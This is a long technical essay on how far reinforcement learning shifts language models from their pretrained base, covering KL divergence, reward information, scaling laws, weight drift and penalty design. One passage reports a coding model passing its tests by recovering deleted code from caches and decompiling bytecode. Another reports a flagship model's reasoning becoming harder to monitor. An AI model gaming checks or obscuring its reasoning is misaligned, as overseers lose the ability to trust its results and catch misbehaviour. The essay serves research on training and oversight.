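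Both figures exceed the minimum for the task as a whole, which is 15.9 nats to go from one success in $10^{20}$ to 36%. A policy that achieved this minimum would write a complete correct chain 36% of the time and one of the base model's usual failures the rest of the time. A network that improves at each step also takes better steps in the attempts that fail, which moves it further from the base model without adding successes. If every step became certain to succeed, the per-step and whole-task calculations would both give 46 nats.

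The number of nats needed depends less on a task's length than on how unreliable the base model is at each step. If the base model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 200-step task about once in 28,500 attempts. Raising each step to 99.5% brings the success rate to 37% and takes 0.035 nats per step, or 6.9 nats in total. The 20-step chain takes almost six times as many nats because its steps started at 10%.

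### What one reward can teach

Distance is one side of the calculation, and information is the other. A reward of 1 or 0 tells the training algorithm whether an attempt succeeded. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in that outcome, in bits, is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and 0.011 bits at 0.1%. At 0.1%, a success carries about 10 bits because it is so rare, but on average 999 of every 1,000 attempts are failures that carry almost nothing. At 99%, a result averages only 0.08 bits, so each attempt also provides little information for making an already reliable model more reliable.

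*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves the stronger negative result that, in the worst case, any training method that learns only from the outcome may need exponentially many rewards to improve much on its base. Real base models aren't worst cases, and the earlier experiments show large gains from modest runs, but the proof rules out any guarantee of such gains that holds for every base model.

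The reward also contains less information about good reasoning than about right answers. Rao and colleagues grouped problems by how many attempts Qwen3-8B needed to produce both an answer that the checking program passed and one that it failed. Three mathematics PhDs then read 100 passed answers from each group. They rejected 28% when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. If a model passes 10% of the time, half of those passes come from bad reasoning, and sound reasoning always passes, the reward contains 0.47 bits about the outcome but only 0.19 bits about whether the reasoning was sound.

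This may explain an odd result in the same paper. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of right and wrong answers. Drawing 16 attempts per problem instead of 2 gave three times as many pairs but a slightly lower average score, 20.7% against 21.7%. The paper attributes the drop to both the flawed answers and the larger shift that rare solutions require. The flawed answers seem the likelier cause, since the minimum shift differs by only about 2 nats per problem.

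*LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while a teacher that supplies a target for each of 1,024 tokens, from a vocabulary of 150,000, could convey about 17,600 bits. A competent model learns far less than this upper limit because it can already predict most of the teacher's tokens.

### Ord's comparison with pretraining

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares these numbers with pretraining. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a token of text can teach a new model at most that much. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits once the model can predict most of what it reads. As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ weights and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens, which gives about 3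 bits of storage per token.

For reinforcement learning, he estimates the information per token from the length of an attempt. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the second wrote about 23,000. If a reward carries at most one bit, one reward per 10,000 tokens gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. He guesses that an attempt at a software or research task that takes a person an hour or more uses about a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that, for the same amount of computation, reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining.

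One bit per attempt is a true upper bound when the reward is 1 or 0. The other inputs are estimates, and the million tokens is a guess. Ord acknowledges that the ratio is only loosely connected to results, because a model may not absorb all the information it receives, graded rewards can carry more than 1 bit, and some information is worth far more than other information. A constant ratio would also only increase the training needed for each gain. For returns to diminish, the ratio would have to worsen as training grows. Ord gives separate figures for scaling.

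He still has to explain why reinforcement learning has worked so well despite the shortage of information. His best guess is that the shortage limits breadth rather than depth, so a model can become very good at the tasks it trains on but should pick up fewer unplanned skills than it did in pretraining. DAPO-32B's lack of improvement on Minerva is consistent with this, but one model's result on one test is weak evidence for a claim about the whole method.

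### Why a few bits can be enough

The total information in training is a poor guide to how much a model improves. The OLMo run in Lambert's lecture had about a million episodes, so its rewards carried at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. By Ord's figures, GPT-4's pretraining carried nearly 4 terabytes. Yet reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, which pretraining can't do.

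Some researchers explain this by how much of the information is relevant to the task. Pretraining teaches a model to predict every next word, and most words in a document have little bearing on whether a task succeeds, so the information the model needs is mixed with information about everything else. A reward for success carries very little information, but all of it concerns the task. On this view, the large ratio compares information of different value, and reinforcement learning could improve a model more than pretraining does per unit of computation on the tasks it targets, even though it provides less information overall.

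This account is an intuition, and nobody has measured what share of pretraining's bits is relevant. Its supporters note that imitating a model's own correct answers usually works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation supplies a target for every token. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because when a model imitates fresh samples from its current distribution, the updates on irrelevant tokens average out to zero, leaving only the effect of selecting correct answers. Self-SFT improved greatly once Chen and colleagues drew new answers for each pass, which suggests that fresh samples matter at least as much as the form of the objective.

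The stronger half of the argument is that reinforcement learning, if it receives few bits, can succeed only where the base model is already close. It could not teach a model English from nothing. Developers deal with this through mid-training, a stage of further pretraining on text that resembles the target tasks, such as records of an agent using tools. Suppose mid-training raises a model's success rate on a task from 0.001% to 1%. The minimum distance to a 90% success rate falls from 10.0 nats to 3.8, and the information per attempt rises by a factor of about 450, from 0.00018 bits to 0.081. Most of the benefit comes from the increase in information, because the distance was not very long even before mid-training, but almost no attempt gave the algorithm anything to learn from.

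In the coin-toss experiment, accuracy rose although the rewards were uninformative, which shows that information and improvement are only loosely related. The paper behind it also bounds the information added when a researcher trains several models this way and keeps the best. Choosing among $N$ finished runs conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or 3 bits for eight runs. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes, this doesn't limit how much better the chosen run is, since a single bit can distinguish a perfect candidate from a poor one.

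### Bits of selection

Another way to divide the credit is to count the bits of selection each stage contributes, meaning how many times it doubles the chance of success. Suppose random typing would complete a task once in $10^{100}$ attempts, pretraining raises that to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Pretraining contributes 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. These invented numbers illustrate the claim that most of what a language model can do comes from imitating human text, however useful reinforcement learning is.

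This holds even for tasks that the base model always fails. For the 20-step chain, reinforcement learning supplies about 65 bits. If random typing gets one step right once in $10^{20}$ attempts, pretraining has supplied about 1,260 bits.

However, the count is flawed because it depends on how much text the task requires. If every answer also had to open with a fixed sentence of 20 tokens, random typing would need about 330 more bits to succeed, all of which would count as pretraining's contribution, even though the task would be no harder for a person. So the ratio supports the broad picture that pretraining contributes more than reinforcement learning, but its exact size means little. The 10-bit figure is more reliable because it depends only on the success rates before and after reinforcement learning and is close to the minimum shift of 8.5 bits (5.9 nats).

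Critics of the count object that some bits matter more than others. Pretraining fills a model with facts that don't affect its safety, such as what a particular bakery sells. Its goals and general way of reasoning may take very little information to specify and still determine what it does with everything else. For example, a working reinforcement learning program fits in about 500 lines of code. At 40 characters a line, that is 160,000 bits, well within the million-bit ceiling of the OLMo run.

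Defenders of the count reply that pretraining shapes goals too. A base model given the text "I'm cold" may well continue with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model can use tools, such predictions can become actions. But the defenders concede that no one has derived a bound from first principles on how quickly reinforcement learning can override what the model learned from human text. The minimum-shift formula is no reassurance, because it applies to any behaviour. A disposition that the base model shows in one answer out of 1,000 can reach 90% with a shift of 5.9 nats, the same as for an equally rare skill.

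## Evidence from large training runs

Most measurements so far come from open models with at most 32 billion weights, trained for a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Some developers now use as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and a shift that is small after a short run could grow in a long one. The main public comparison at large scale is for R1-Zero, where 86.0% of the 671 billion weights were unchanged from the base under a loose tolerance. No frontier laboratory appears to have published the KL divergence or the total weight change between a heavily trained model and its base, so the rest of the evidence is indirect.

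### Reinforcement learning's share of the compute

Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model Composer 1.5 by scaling reinforcement learning 20 times further than before on the same pretrained model (*Introducing Composer 1.5*, 2026). Post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining did. The announcement gives no breakdown, so some of that compute may have gone to stages other than reinforcement learning. Cursor reports that scores on its internal benchmark kept rising with scale, most of all on difficult tasks.

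Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL". The additional training includes continued pretraining, so the share of reinforcement learning alone could be much lower. Comparing Composer 2.5 with Kimi K2.5 would also measure the changes from both stages together. A better starting point would be the model just before reinforcement learning, which probably only Cursor has.

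xAI made a similar claim about Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a chart from the launch video which suggests that reinforcement learning had reached the same amount of compute as pretraining. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports xAI's statement that this was ten times what it had spent on reinforcement learning for Grok 3. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* adds that xAI used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs and extended its checkable training problems well beyond mathematics and code.

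OpenAI has published charts of relative reinforcement learning compute, but not the share of total training compute that reinforcement learning used. Ord interprets the charts as showing that o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. He reports a widespread belief that even o3's reinforcement learning used much less compute than its pretraining.

Only outside estimates are available for other companies. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the post-training compute of Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5% of pretraining compute, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at under 5% when it launched. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, but were probably close. Informal guesses for frontier models range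 from about 20% of all training compute to more than half. Claims about "large runs" therefore cover very different amounts of reinforcement learning, and the estimates for Qwen and Gemini are too old to describe current models.

Kourabi and Patel also claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training drove 18 months of gains. If so, the distance between GPT-4o's base and GPT-5 would be the most informative number on this subject. It would still not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they also report that OpenAI feeds data from its post-training programs back into mid-training.

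### Ord's reading of OpenAI's curves

The best-known public data on scaling are two charts that OpenAI released with o1. Both plot accuracy on the AIME against a logarithmic horizontal axis that spans a factor of 100. Accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% as the model gets more compute for answering each question, and from about 33% to 66% as it gets more reinforcement learning.

Ord reasons that accuracy rises half as much with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute as with each tenfold increase in inference compute. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take 100 times more inference compute or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI chart that combines the training of o1 and o3 is roughly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

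Ord also checks the ratio against charts of accuracy and tokens used. o3, trained with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needs about a third of o3's tokens on two other tests, which would fit a further tenfold increase. But Ord inferred that increase from the rule, so this result can't confirm the rule.

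Ord concludes that reinforcement learning can't be scaled cheaply for much longer. When it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

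Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are too thin to support the 10,000-fold figure. Ord estimates slopes from a few points, and outsiders don't know the details that scaling trends often depend on. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one published comparison, at much smaller scale, an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. OpenAI also had little reason to use compute efficiently while reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost, and better training tasks have probably steepened the curve since. Doubling the slope on the o1 chart would reduce the 10,000 to 100, which would remove most of Ord's gap.

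Epoch AI agrees that running more inference is often cheaper than reinforcement learning for tasks that a model can already solve with enough inference. But it says reinforcement learning also lets models solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before, largely by making longer outputs productive. That would be evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base already has, but nobody has published a test that gives the base of a frontier model thousands of attempts at those tasks.

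These curves show accuracy, not how far the model moved from its base. By the minimum-shift formula, raising accuracy from 26% to 88% requires a shift of only about 0.85 nats per answer on average. The true minimum is higher if some problems improved much more than others, but the chart shows only averages. The accuracy curve would look the same whether ten thousand times more compute produced a small shift that was hard to find or a large one.

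Longer answers are a better reason to expect a large total divergence. Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, which is probably close to the model 3.7 started from. With equal numbers of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens productively. If answers grew that much at the same average divergence per token, the 30 nats in the earlier worked example would become 900. A limit on KL per answer would count most of this increase as drift, even though the average divergence per token had not changed.

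### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Several papers have tried to replace slopes read off charts with fitted formulas. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a saturating curve, which later papers write as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

where $R(C)$ is the score after compute $C$, $R_0$ the starting score and $A$ the ceiling. The score has covered half of the distance to the ceiling when $C$ reaches $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$. The exponent $B$ sets how fast it climbs. Going from a tenth of the total gain to nine tenths takes a factor of $81^{1/B}$ in compute, which is 81 when $B$ is 1 and about 6,600 when $B$ is 0.5.

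The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them makes the fits less stable. The scores come from 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, with 16 answers to each. The law therefore describes improvement on familiar kinds of problem and does not cover changes in the model's other behaviour.

Most groups can't afford to train until the score levels off. Over the middle of the curve, the formula is close to a straight line against the logarithm of compute,

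$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\mathrm{lin}}\log(C/C_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

with $R_0$ now the score at a reference amount of compute $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses this form because its runs were too short to pin down the ceiling. The difficulty is easy to reproduce. At the midpoint, the saturating curve rises by $(A-R_0)B/4$ for each unit of $\ln C$. A total gain of 60 points with $B$ at 0.5 and a total gain of 40 points with $B$ at 0.75 both give 7.5 points, or about 17 points per tenfold increase. That is close to the slope of the o1 chart. Two runs could look alike for a long stretch and end 20 points apart.

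*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested how well both formulas predict the later part of a run. Both had an average $R^2$ above 0.99 on the data used to fit them. Their forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but more variable in coding and planning, where training is noisier. Ord's estimate for a GPT-sized gain extends a straight line by a factor of a million, far outside any range in which these forecasts have proved reliable.

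If training only makes known solutions more reliable, single-attempt accuracy should level off near the share of problems that the base model can solve in many attempts. A higher plateau would be evidence of new abilities. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, the base model's single-attempt score on Omni-MATH was almost 59 points below the share of problems it solved in 256 attempts, and no trained model gained more than about 18 points. Large further gains from more compute would therefore not show that a model had gained new abilities unless its score passed that share.

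Larger runs may also use their compute differently. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems, an easy set that it solved 30% to 60% of the time and a hard set that it solved at most once in 16 attempts. On both sets, the best number of answers to sample per problem grew with the compute budget. Sampling more answers on the easy set mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, while on the hard set it helped the model find rare correct answers and so solve more of the problems.

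Small-run results on coverage may not carry over to large runs, partly because a group of eight answers usually misses a rare solution, and a developer with a large budget can afford much bigger groups. Cheng and colleagues also found average reward much easier to predict than pass@k, so a smooth accuracy curve is no guide to coverage.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives similar evidence from a production run. It reports that the model learned to solve most of its training problems, so the company kept selecting and creating harder ones during the run. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model being trained has to reimplement it so that the tests pass.

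The model also found workarounds for these tasks. Once it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover Python cache by working out the file format, and once it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an external API. The base model had surely read about decompilers, and without a count of how often it tries the same workarounds, we can't tell whether training created a new ability or made a rare one common.

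### Weight updates between machines

Large runs produce one kind of direct measurement, a count of the stored weights that change, because of how developers move weights between machines. They usually train on one group of machines and sample answers on another, so they have to send the new weights, about a terabyte for a frontier model, after every step or every few steps. Since rounding leaves most stored weights the same after a single step, several teams now send only the ones that changed.

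Miahi and Belilovsky measured this on models with up to 7 billion weights. Figures for bigger models come from Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, from *Delta Weight Sync* in the documentation of the open training framework slime, and from Baseten, a company that hosts models. The slime documentation describes a design case. Baseten describes a test file, and it is unclear how the company made it.

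| Source | Model | Stored weights unchanged between updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 0.5 to 7 billion weights | about 99% |
| Fireworks AI | checkpoint of 1,024 GiB | more than 98% |
| slime | 355 billion weights | about 97% |
| Baseten | GLM-5.3 | about 99.9% |

Fireworks AI says that its system supported Cursor's training run for Composer 2, which used three or four clusters around the world. This is about as close as public evidence gets to a large commercial run. Fireworks also gives sample figures in which the average update was 20.3 GiB, or 1.98% of the full checkpoint, but it doesn't say which run they came from.

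These percentages show that the rounding effect holds at large scale, but they are weak evidence about total drift. Suppose 1% of the weights change at each of 1,000 steps. If the same weights change every time, 99% of the weights never change. If each step changes a random 1%, almost every weight changes at least once. A weight near a rounding boundary can also flip back and forth for the whole run and finish where it began.

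Miahi and Belilovsky provide a small clue about which case is more realistic. They compared models up to eight steps apart and found that more than 98% of the stored weights were identical. If each step had changed a new random 1% of the weights, only about 92% would have stayed the same. So the changes accumulate more slowly than random changes would, either because the same weights keep moving or because many changes reverse.

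The rough formula from the discussion of rounding can be used to estimate the change over longer runs. If 2% of the weights have changed after 8 steps and each weight drifts at random, about a fifth would have changed after 1,000 steps and about half after 10,000. If each weight instead keeps moving in one direction, 84% would have changed after 1,000 steps. The 2% figure is consistent with both assumptions, and it comes from 400-step runs on small models.

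A developer could measure the total weight change from files it already has by comparing the first snapshot with the last. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes an open version of the system that stores a full snapshot every ten updates by default, along with the changes in between. It also lists, as future work, taking a snapshot whenever cumulative drift passes a limit, which would require tracking this total. Measuring the output shift would require running both models over the same answers, which takes very little compute compared with the training itself.

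### Readable reasoning as a sign of distance

The remaining evidence is the text that these models write. Pretraining teaches a model to reason in the way people write, and a reward for the right final answer does not keep the chain of thought readable. The argument is that if reinforcement learning had thoroughly changed the model, its reasoning should by now look like a private code, or even random tokens. It still looks mostly like ordinary language, so reinforcement learning has probably moved the model a short way compared with pretraining.

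Supporters compare a student's first notes on number theory with the notes she writes decades later as a research mathematician. As a student she could not have followed the later notes, even those in plain words, whereas people can mostly follow what a reasoning model writes. Supporters also cite AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning on games against itself and within days surpassed what human players had learned over centuries. Reinforcement learning can create knowledge on that scale, but mathematicians who read a language model's proofs can mostly understand the steps using concepts they already have.

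The argument is somewhat persuasive as a claim about average output distance. Readable text is usually predictable under the base model, and predictable text has a low divergence per token. A model whose reasoning consisted of random tokens would be several nats from its base at almost every position.

Reasoning can stay readable through a very long run even if nothing in training rewards readability. Training updates to a word that doesn't affect the answer roughly cancel out, so the model can keep using it as before. Ordinary language may also be an efficient way to reason. Developers can also restore readability after reinforcement learning. Informal descriptions of current recipes include having a model rewrite a long solution as a tidy one and training on the result, or distilling several specialized models into one. A readable chain of thought may partly reflect these later stages.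 Developers also don't always release the raw reasoning of their strongest models, so outsiders are judging from a selection.

Readability is also a coarse measure of how far a model has moved from its base. The fixed opening sentence in the earlier example added 20 nats, but a reader would notice nothing odd if the sentence were fluent and sensible.

The reasoning of some recent models contains words used in strange senses and clipped or ungrammatical phrases. Suppose that at one token in 200, a model writes an odd word where the base would have written "therefore", and that the base gives the odd word a probability of one in a million. Over a 5,000-token answer, this comes to 25 odd words and about 345 nats of divergence from the base, yet the model could be reasoning exactly as before. Strange wording is therefore good evidence that the outputs have moved but weak evidence that the model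 has learned anything.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor, meaning that it was harder to catch misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. The report weakens the claim that readability is holding steady as training grows, but it doesn't measure how far the model has moved from its base. Monitoring can get harder for reasons that have little to do with distance. For example, a model may do more of its reasoning without writing it down, compress its notes, or write fluent text that leaves out an important step.

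Some commenters reject the inference, arguing that a model's internal computation can change while its text stays readable. Chess masters and mathematicians often reach a move or an idea in a way they can't describe, then explain it in familiar terms. A language model could likewise learn new internal ways of judging which lines of reasoning are promising while still writing the same kind of sentences. Those who make the readability argument accept this, and claim only that reinforcement learning can't have transformed the model completely while its reasoning stayed legible.

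The two positions are about different distances. If the model's outputs are close to the base's on every prompt, the KL divergence is small whatever happens inside the network. But readers see outputs only on the prompts they check. Training could change how the model judges while leaving most of its text the same. The change might then appear in a few decisions, or in situations nobody has sampled, and readable text elsewhere would not help find it.

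## What a tight limit would cost

A developer could limit how far reinforcement learning moves a model from its base. Models trained without a limit seem to stay near their base, which suggests that a limit would remove little of what they gain from training. Researchers have tested parts of this argument by varying the limit, and they found that how much of the gain is lost depends a good deal on how the limit works.

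### Ways to enforce a limit

The simplest method is a KL penalty with a fixed weight β, which penalizes distance from the base without capping it. The size of the penalty is easy to misjudge because it applies to the whole answer. The worked example with one changed token in 50 ended 30 nats from its base. With β at 0.05, the penalty for that distance is 1.5, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer, so no improvement in accuracy could offset it. With β at 0.001, the penalty is 0.03, and any improvement of more than three percentage points outweighs it.

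A controller adjusts β during training to reach a chosen KL. According to Lambert, the first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models did this with

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta\,\Big(1+0.1\cdot\min\{0.2,\ \max\{-0.2,\ d/d^{*}-1\}\}\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the measured KL and $d^{*}$ is the target. β grows by 2% per step when $d$ is at least 20% above the target, and shrinks by 2% per step when $d$ is at least 20% below it. Runs with different random seeds then end at about the same KL, which makes them easier to compare. But a run can overshoot the target for a long time, because β needs about 116 steps to grow tenfold.

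Developers can also stop training when the KL reaches the limit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that a KL penalty has much the same effect when the reward comes from a learned model. The true score, approximated by a separate "gold" reward model, depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalty made that score level off earlier but didn't improve it at any given distance, though the paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. With checkable rewards, stopping early seems to give up little in at least one small run. If Yue and colleagues had stopped their GRPO run on Omni-MATH at step 150 instead of step 450, they would have kept 82% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and more of the coverage.

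The last method is a hard budget. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, give the classic form, from an older algorithm called TRPO. Each update maximizes the expected advantage subject to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le\delta$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model just before the update. This limits each step but not the total. KL grows roughly with the square of the distance travelled, so 100 updates of 0.01 nats each add up to about 1 nat if they go in unrelated directions and about 100 nats if they all go the same way. To cap the total, the developer has to measure from the base and undo or shrink any update that breaks the ceiling.

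The best model under a total budget has the same form as the best model under a penalty. Both reweight the base model's answers, and under a total budget, β takes the value that exactly uses up the budget. All four methods therefore have the same kind of target policy and differ mainly in how training reaches it.

### Scores under a stronger penalty

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with penalty weights from 0 to 1. Training software can estimate the KL from the model's own answers in more than one way. If $r$ is the base model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, the two common estimates are

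$$K_1=-\ln r,\qquad K_3=r-1-\ln r$$

$K_1$ and $K_3$ both average to the true KL, but $K_3$ varies less. For the token that rises from 2% to 20%, the true KL is 0.30. $K_1$ is 2.30 when the model draws that token and −0.20 when it draws the alternative, while $K_3$ is 1.40 and 0.02 in the same two cases.

The software can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Shah and colleagues found that $K_1$ gives the correct gradient when it is in the reward. When it is in the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so the run has no effective limit at any β, and the added noise made some runs unstable. $K_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β above zero.

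Training was stable with $K_3$ in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO software. But at each token, the gradient of $K_3$ is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{policy})$, which heavily penalizes the policy for dropping tokens that the base model uses. If Yue and colleagues used the usual software, it is even harder to explain why their small penalty lowered pass@128.

The scores below are for training with $K_1$ in the reward. The mathematics tests resemble the training problems, and the science questions come from college-level sections of MMLU.

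| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, β = 0.05 | Qwen, β = 0.1 | Llama before | Llama, β = 0.05 | Llama, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 61.4 | 32.6 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| MATH2 | 22.6 | 36.4 | 34.6 | 9.7 | 22.6 | 19.9 |
| Physics | 28.2 | 50.8 | 41.9 | 43.2 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| Chemistry | 25.0 | 43.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | 51.6 | 47.6 |
| Biology | 39.8 | 64.7 | 51.7 | 59.2 | 79.6 | 76.8 |

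Doubling the weight reduced the Qwen model's gain on MATH500 by 2.6 points, about an eighth, and its gain in biology by 13 points, about half. Llama lost less, but it too lost more on the science questions than on MATH500. During training, smaller weights gave higher accuracy on held-out mathematics problems.

The stronger penalty probably caused these losses by slowing learning in runs that ended after 250 steps. With β at 0.1, the best possible policy under the penalty would still multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which would bring its accuracy close to 100% on nearly every problem that the base sometimes solves. Part of what Qwen learned may have been how to answer in the chat format. Before training, it scored 43.0% on MATH500 without that format and 26.3% with it. A strong penalty would delay this learning in every subject at once.

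A penalty can also help keep training stable. Many large runs are asynchronous, so they train on answers from slightly older versions of the model. When Shah and colleagues trained this way, runs without a penalty became unstable, and adding one with a weight of 0.005 kept training stable. The Qwen model then reached 66.4% on MATH500, though other settings had also changed.

### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

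*DAPO* (2025) leaves out the penalty, arguing that it is unnecessary because a model that learns long reasoning can diverge significantly from its starting point. *Magistral* (2025), on the reasoning models of the French company Mistral, similarly argues that the policy "diverges substantially regardless" and that keeping a second copy of the model to compute the penalty wastes compute. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) agrees with Lambert that checkable rewards remove a main reason for the penalty, and adds that the penalty may hold back learning.

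Two teams justified dropping the penalty by pointing to how far their models move, which conflicts with the idea that unconstrained runs move little. The conflict may come from the unit of measurement, since a small distance per token can add up to a large one per answer.

Other teams kept a penalty because training failed without one. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that runs without it easily collapsed, and that a weight of 0.0001 prevented this. *APO* (2025) studied models that reason about images. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and led on a mathematics test at most steps, but its score later declined while the penalized model kept improving. The penalized model also did better throughout on general benchmarks. The paper attributes the decline to forgetting. If that is right, the penalty slowed learning at first but protected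 the model's performance later.

Developers can also stabilize training without penalizing distance from the base. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the terminal agents in *Tmax* without this penalty. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps until the team sampled 32 answers per problem instead of 8, kept the output layer at higher precision and made the software that runs the tasks more reliable. They also skipped training on tokens whose probabilities had shifted too much since the model wrote them. This limits drift over a few updates, as clipping does, but doesn't limit the total distance from the base.

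### More gain from the same KL

A tight limit would do less harm if training wasted less of the model's movement. To measure this waste, Chen, Wang and Yan started with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that Alibaba had already trained to reason. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems and trained on this fixed batch for dozens of steps, far more than usual. Scores rose quickly, then stalled as the probabilities of individual tokens drifted. In one set of runs, the model barely improved until it had moved 0.01 nats per token from its start, and most of the gain came between 0.01 and 0.03. With a strong penalty, the model did not improve significantly.

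They then retrained the starting model, using the overtrained copy as a guide. The reward for each token in the batch was the log of the ratio of the copy's probability to the starting model's. Clipping kept the new model close to the starting model, and training stopped after ten steps. They repeated the procedure with fresh batches and, from the fourth batch on, computed the reward differently. The scores are averages over three mathematics competitions, and KL(trained ‖ starting) is measured per token.

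| Model | Average score | KL per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 67.9 | 0 |
| Trained directly, 1 batch | 73.8 | 0.041 |
| Trained directly, 2 batches | 74.0 | 0.054 |
| Guided by the copy, 1 batch | 71.1 | 0.010 |
| Guided by the copy, 2 batches | 73.6 | 0.026 |
| Guided by the copy, 3 batches | 76.4 | 0.037 |
| Guided by the copy, 6 batches | 80.6 | 0.073 |

After one batch, the guided model had a little over half of the direct model's gain with a quarter of the KL. After three batches, it had gained more than the direct model while staying slightly closer to the base. Much of the movement in direct training was therefore unnecessary, which suggests that a well-designed limit could sacrifice little performance. However, an ordinary limit doesn't remove the unnecessary movement. Tightening the constraint on direct training only lowered the best score it could reach.

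Even with better use of KL, the guided model gained another 4.2 points as its KL rose from 0.037 to 0.073, so a limit of 0.04 would have removed about a third of its total gain. The evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers used one of the three competitions to choose their settings, which probably inflates the trained models' scores.

### From short moves to cheap limits

Unconstrained runs move a model fairly little on the average token, but the movement adds up over a long answer. At 0.037 nats per token, a 10,000-token answer would be 370 nats from the starting model. A developer might read that reinforcement learning moves models a short way and therefore set a budget of 10 nats per answer, which would block most of that movement.

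A run's gains need no more than the distance the run covered, and the minimum-KL bound shows that they usually need far less. A limit can't remove more than the whole gain, so its effect also depends on how large that gain is. For the terminal agents, reinforcement learning raised a 9-billion-weight Qwen 3.5 model from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. A 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.6 model went from 43.6% to 43.9%, which is within the noise, so a limit on that last stage of training would not have hurt it on this test. But its developers had presumably already used reinforcement learning on it, and a limit measured from the pretrained model would include that earlier movement.

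The inference is weakest in its last step, from the average distance to a limit at or below it. Suppose a base model solves half of its training problems 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. The best use of a limit on the average distance is to multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every problem. A limit of 1.72 nats per answer allows a factor of 1,000, which raises the success rate to 99.9% on the easy problems and 50% on the hard ones. A limit of 0.48 nats allows a factor of 100, which raises the rates to 99% and 9%.

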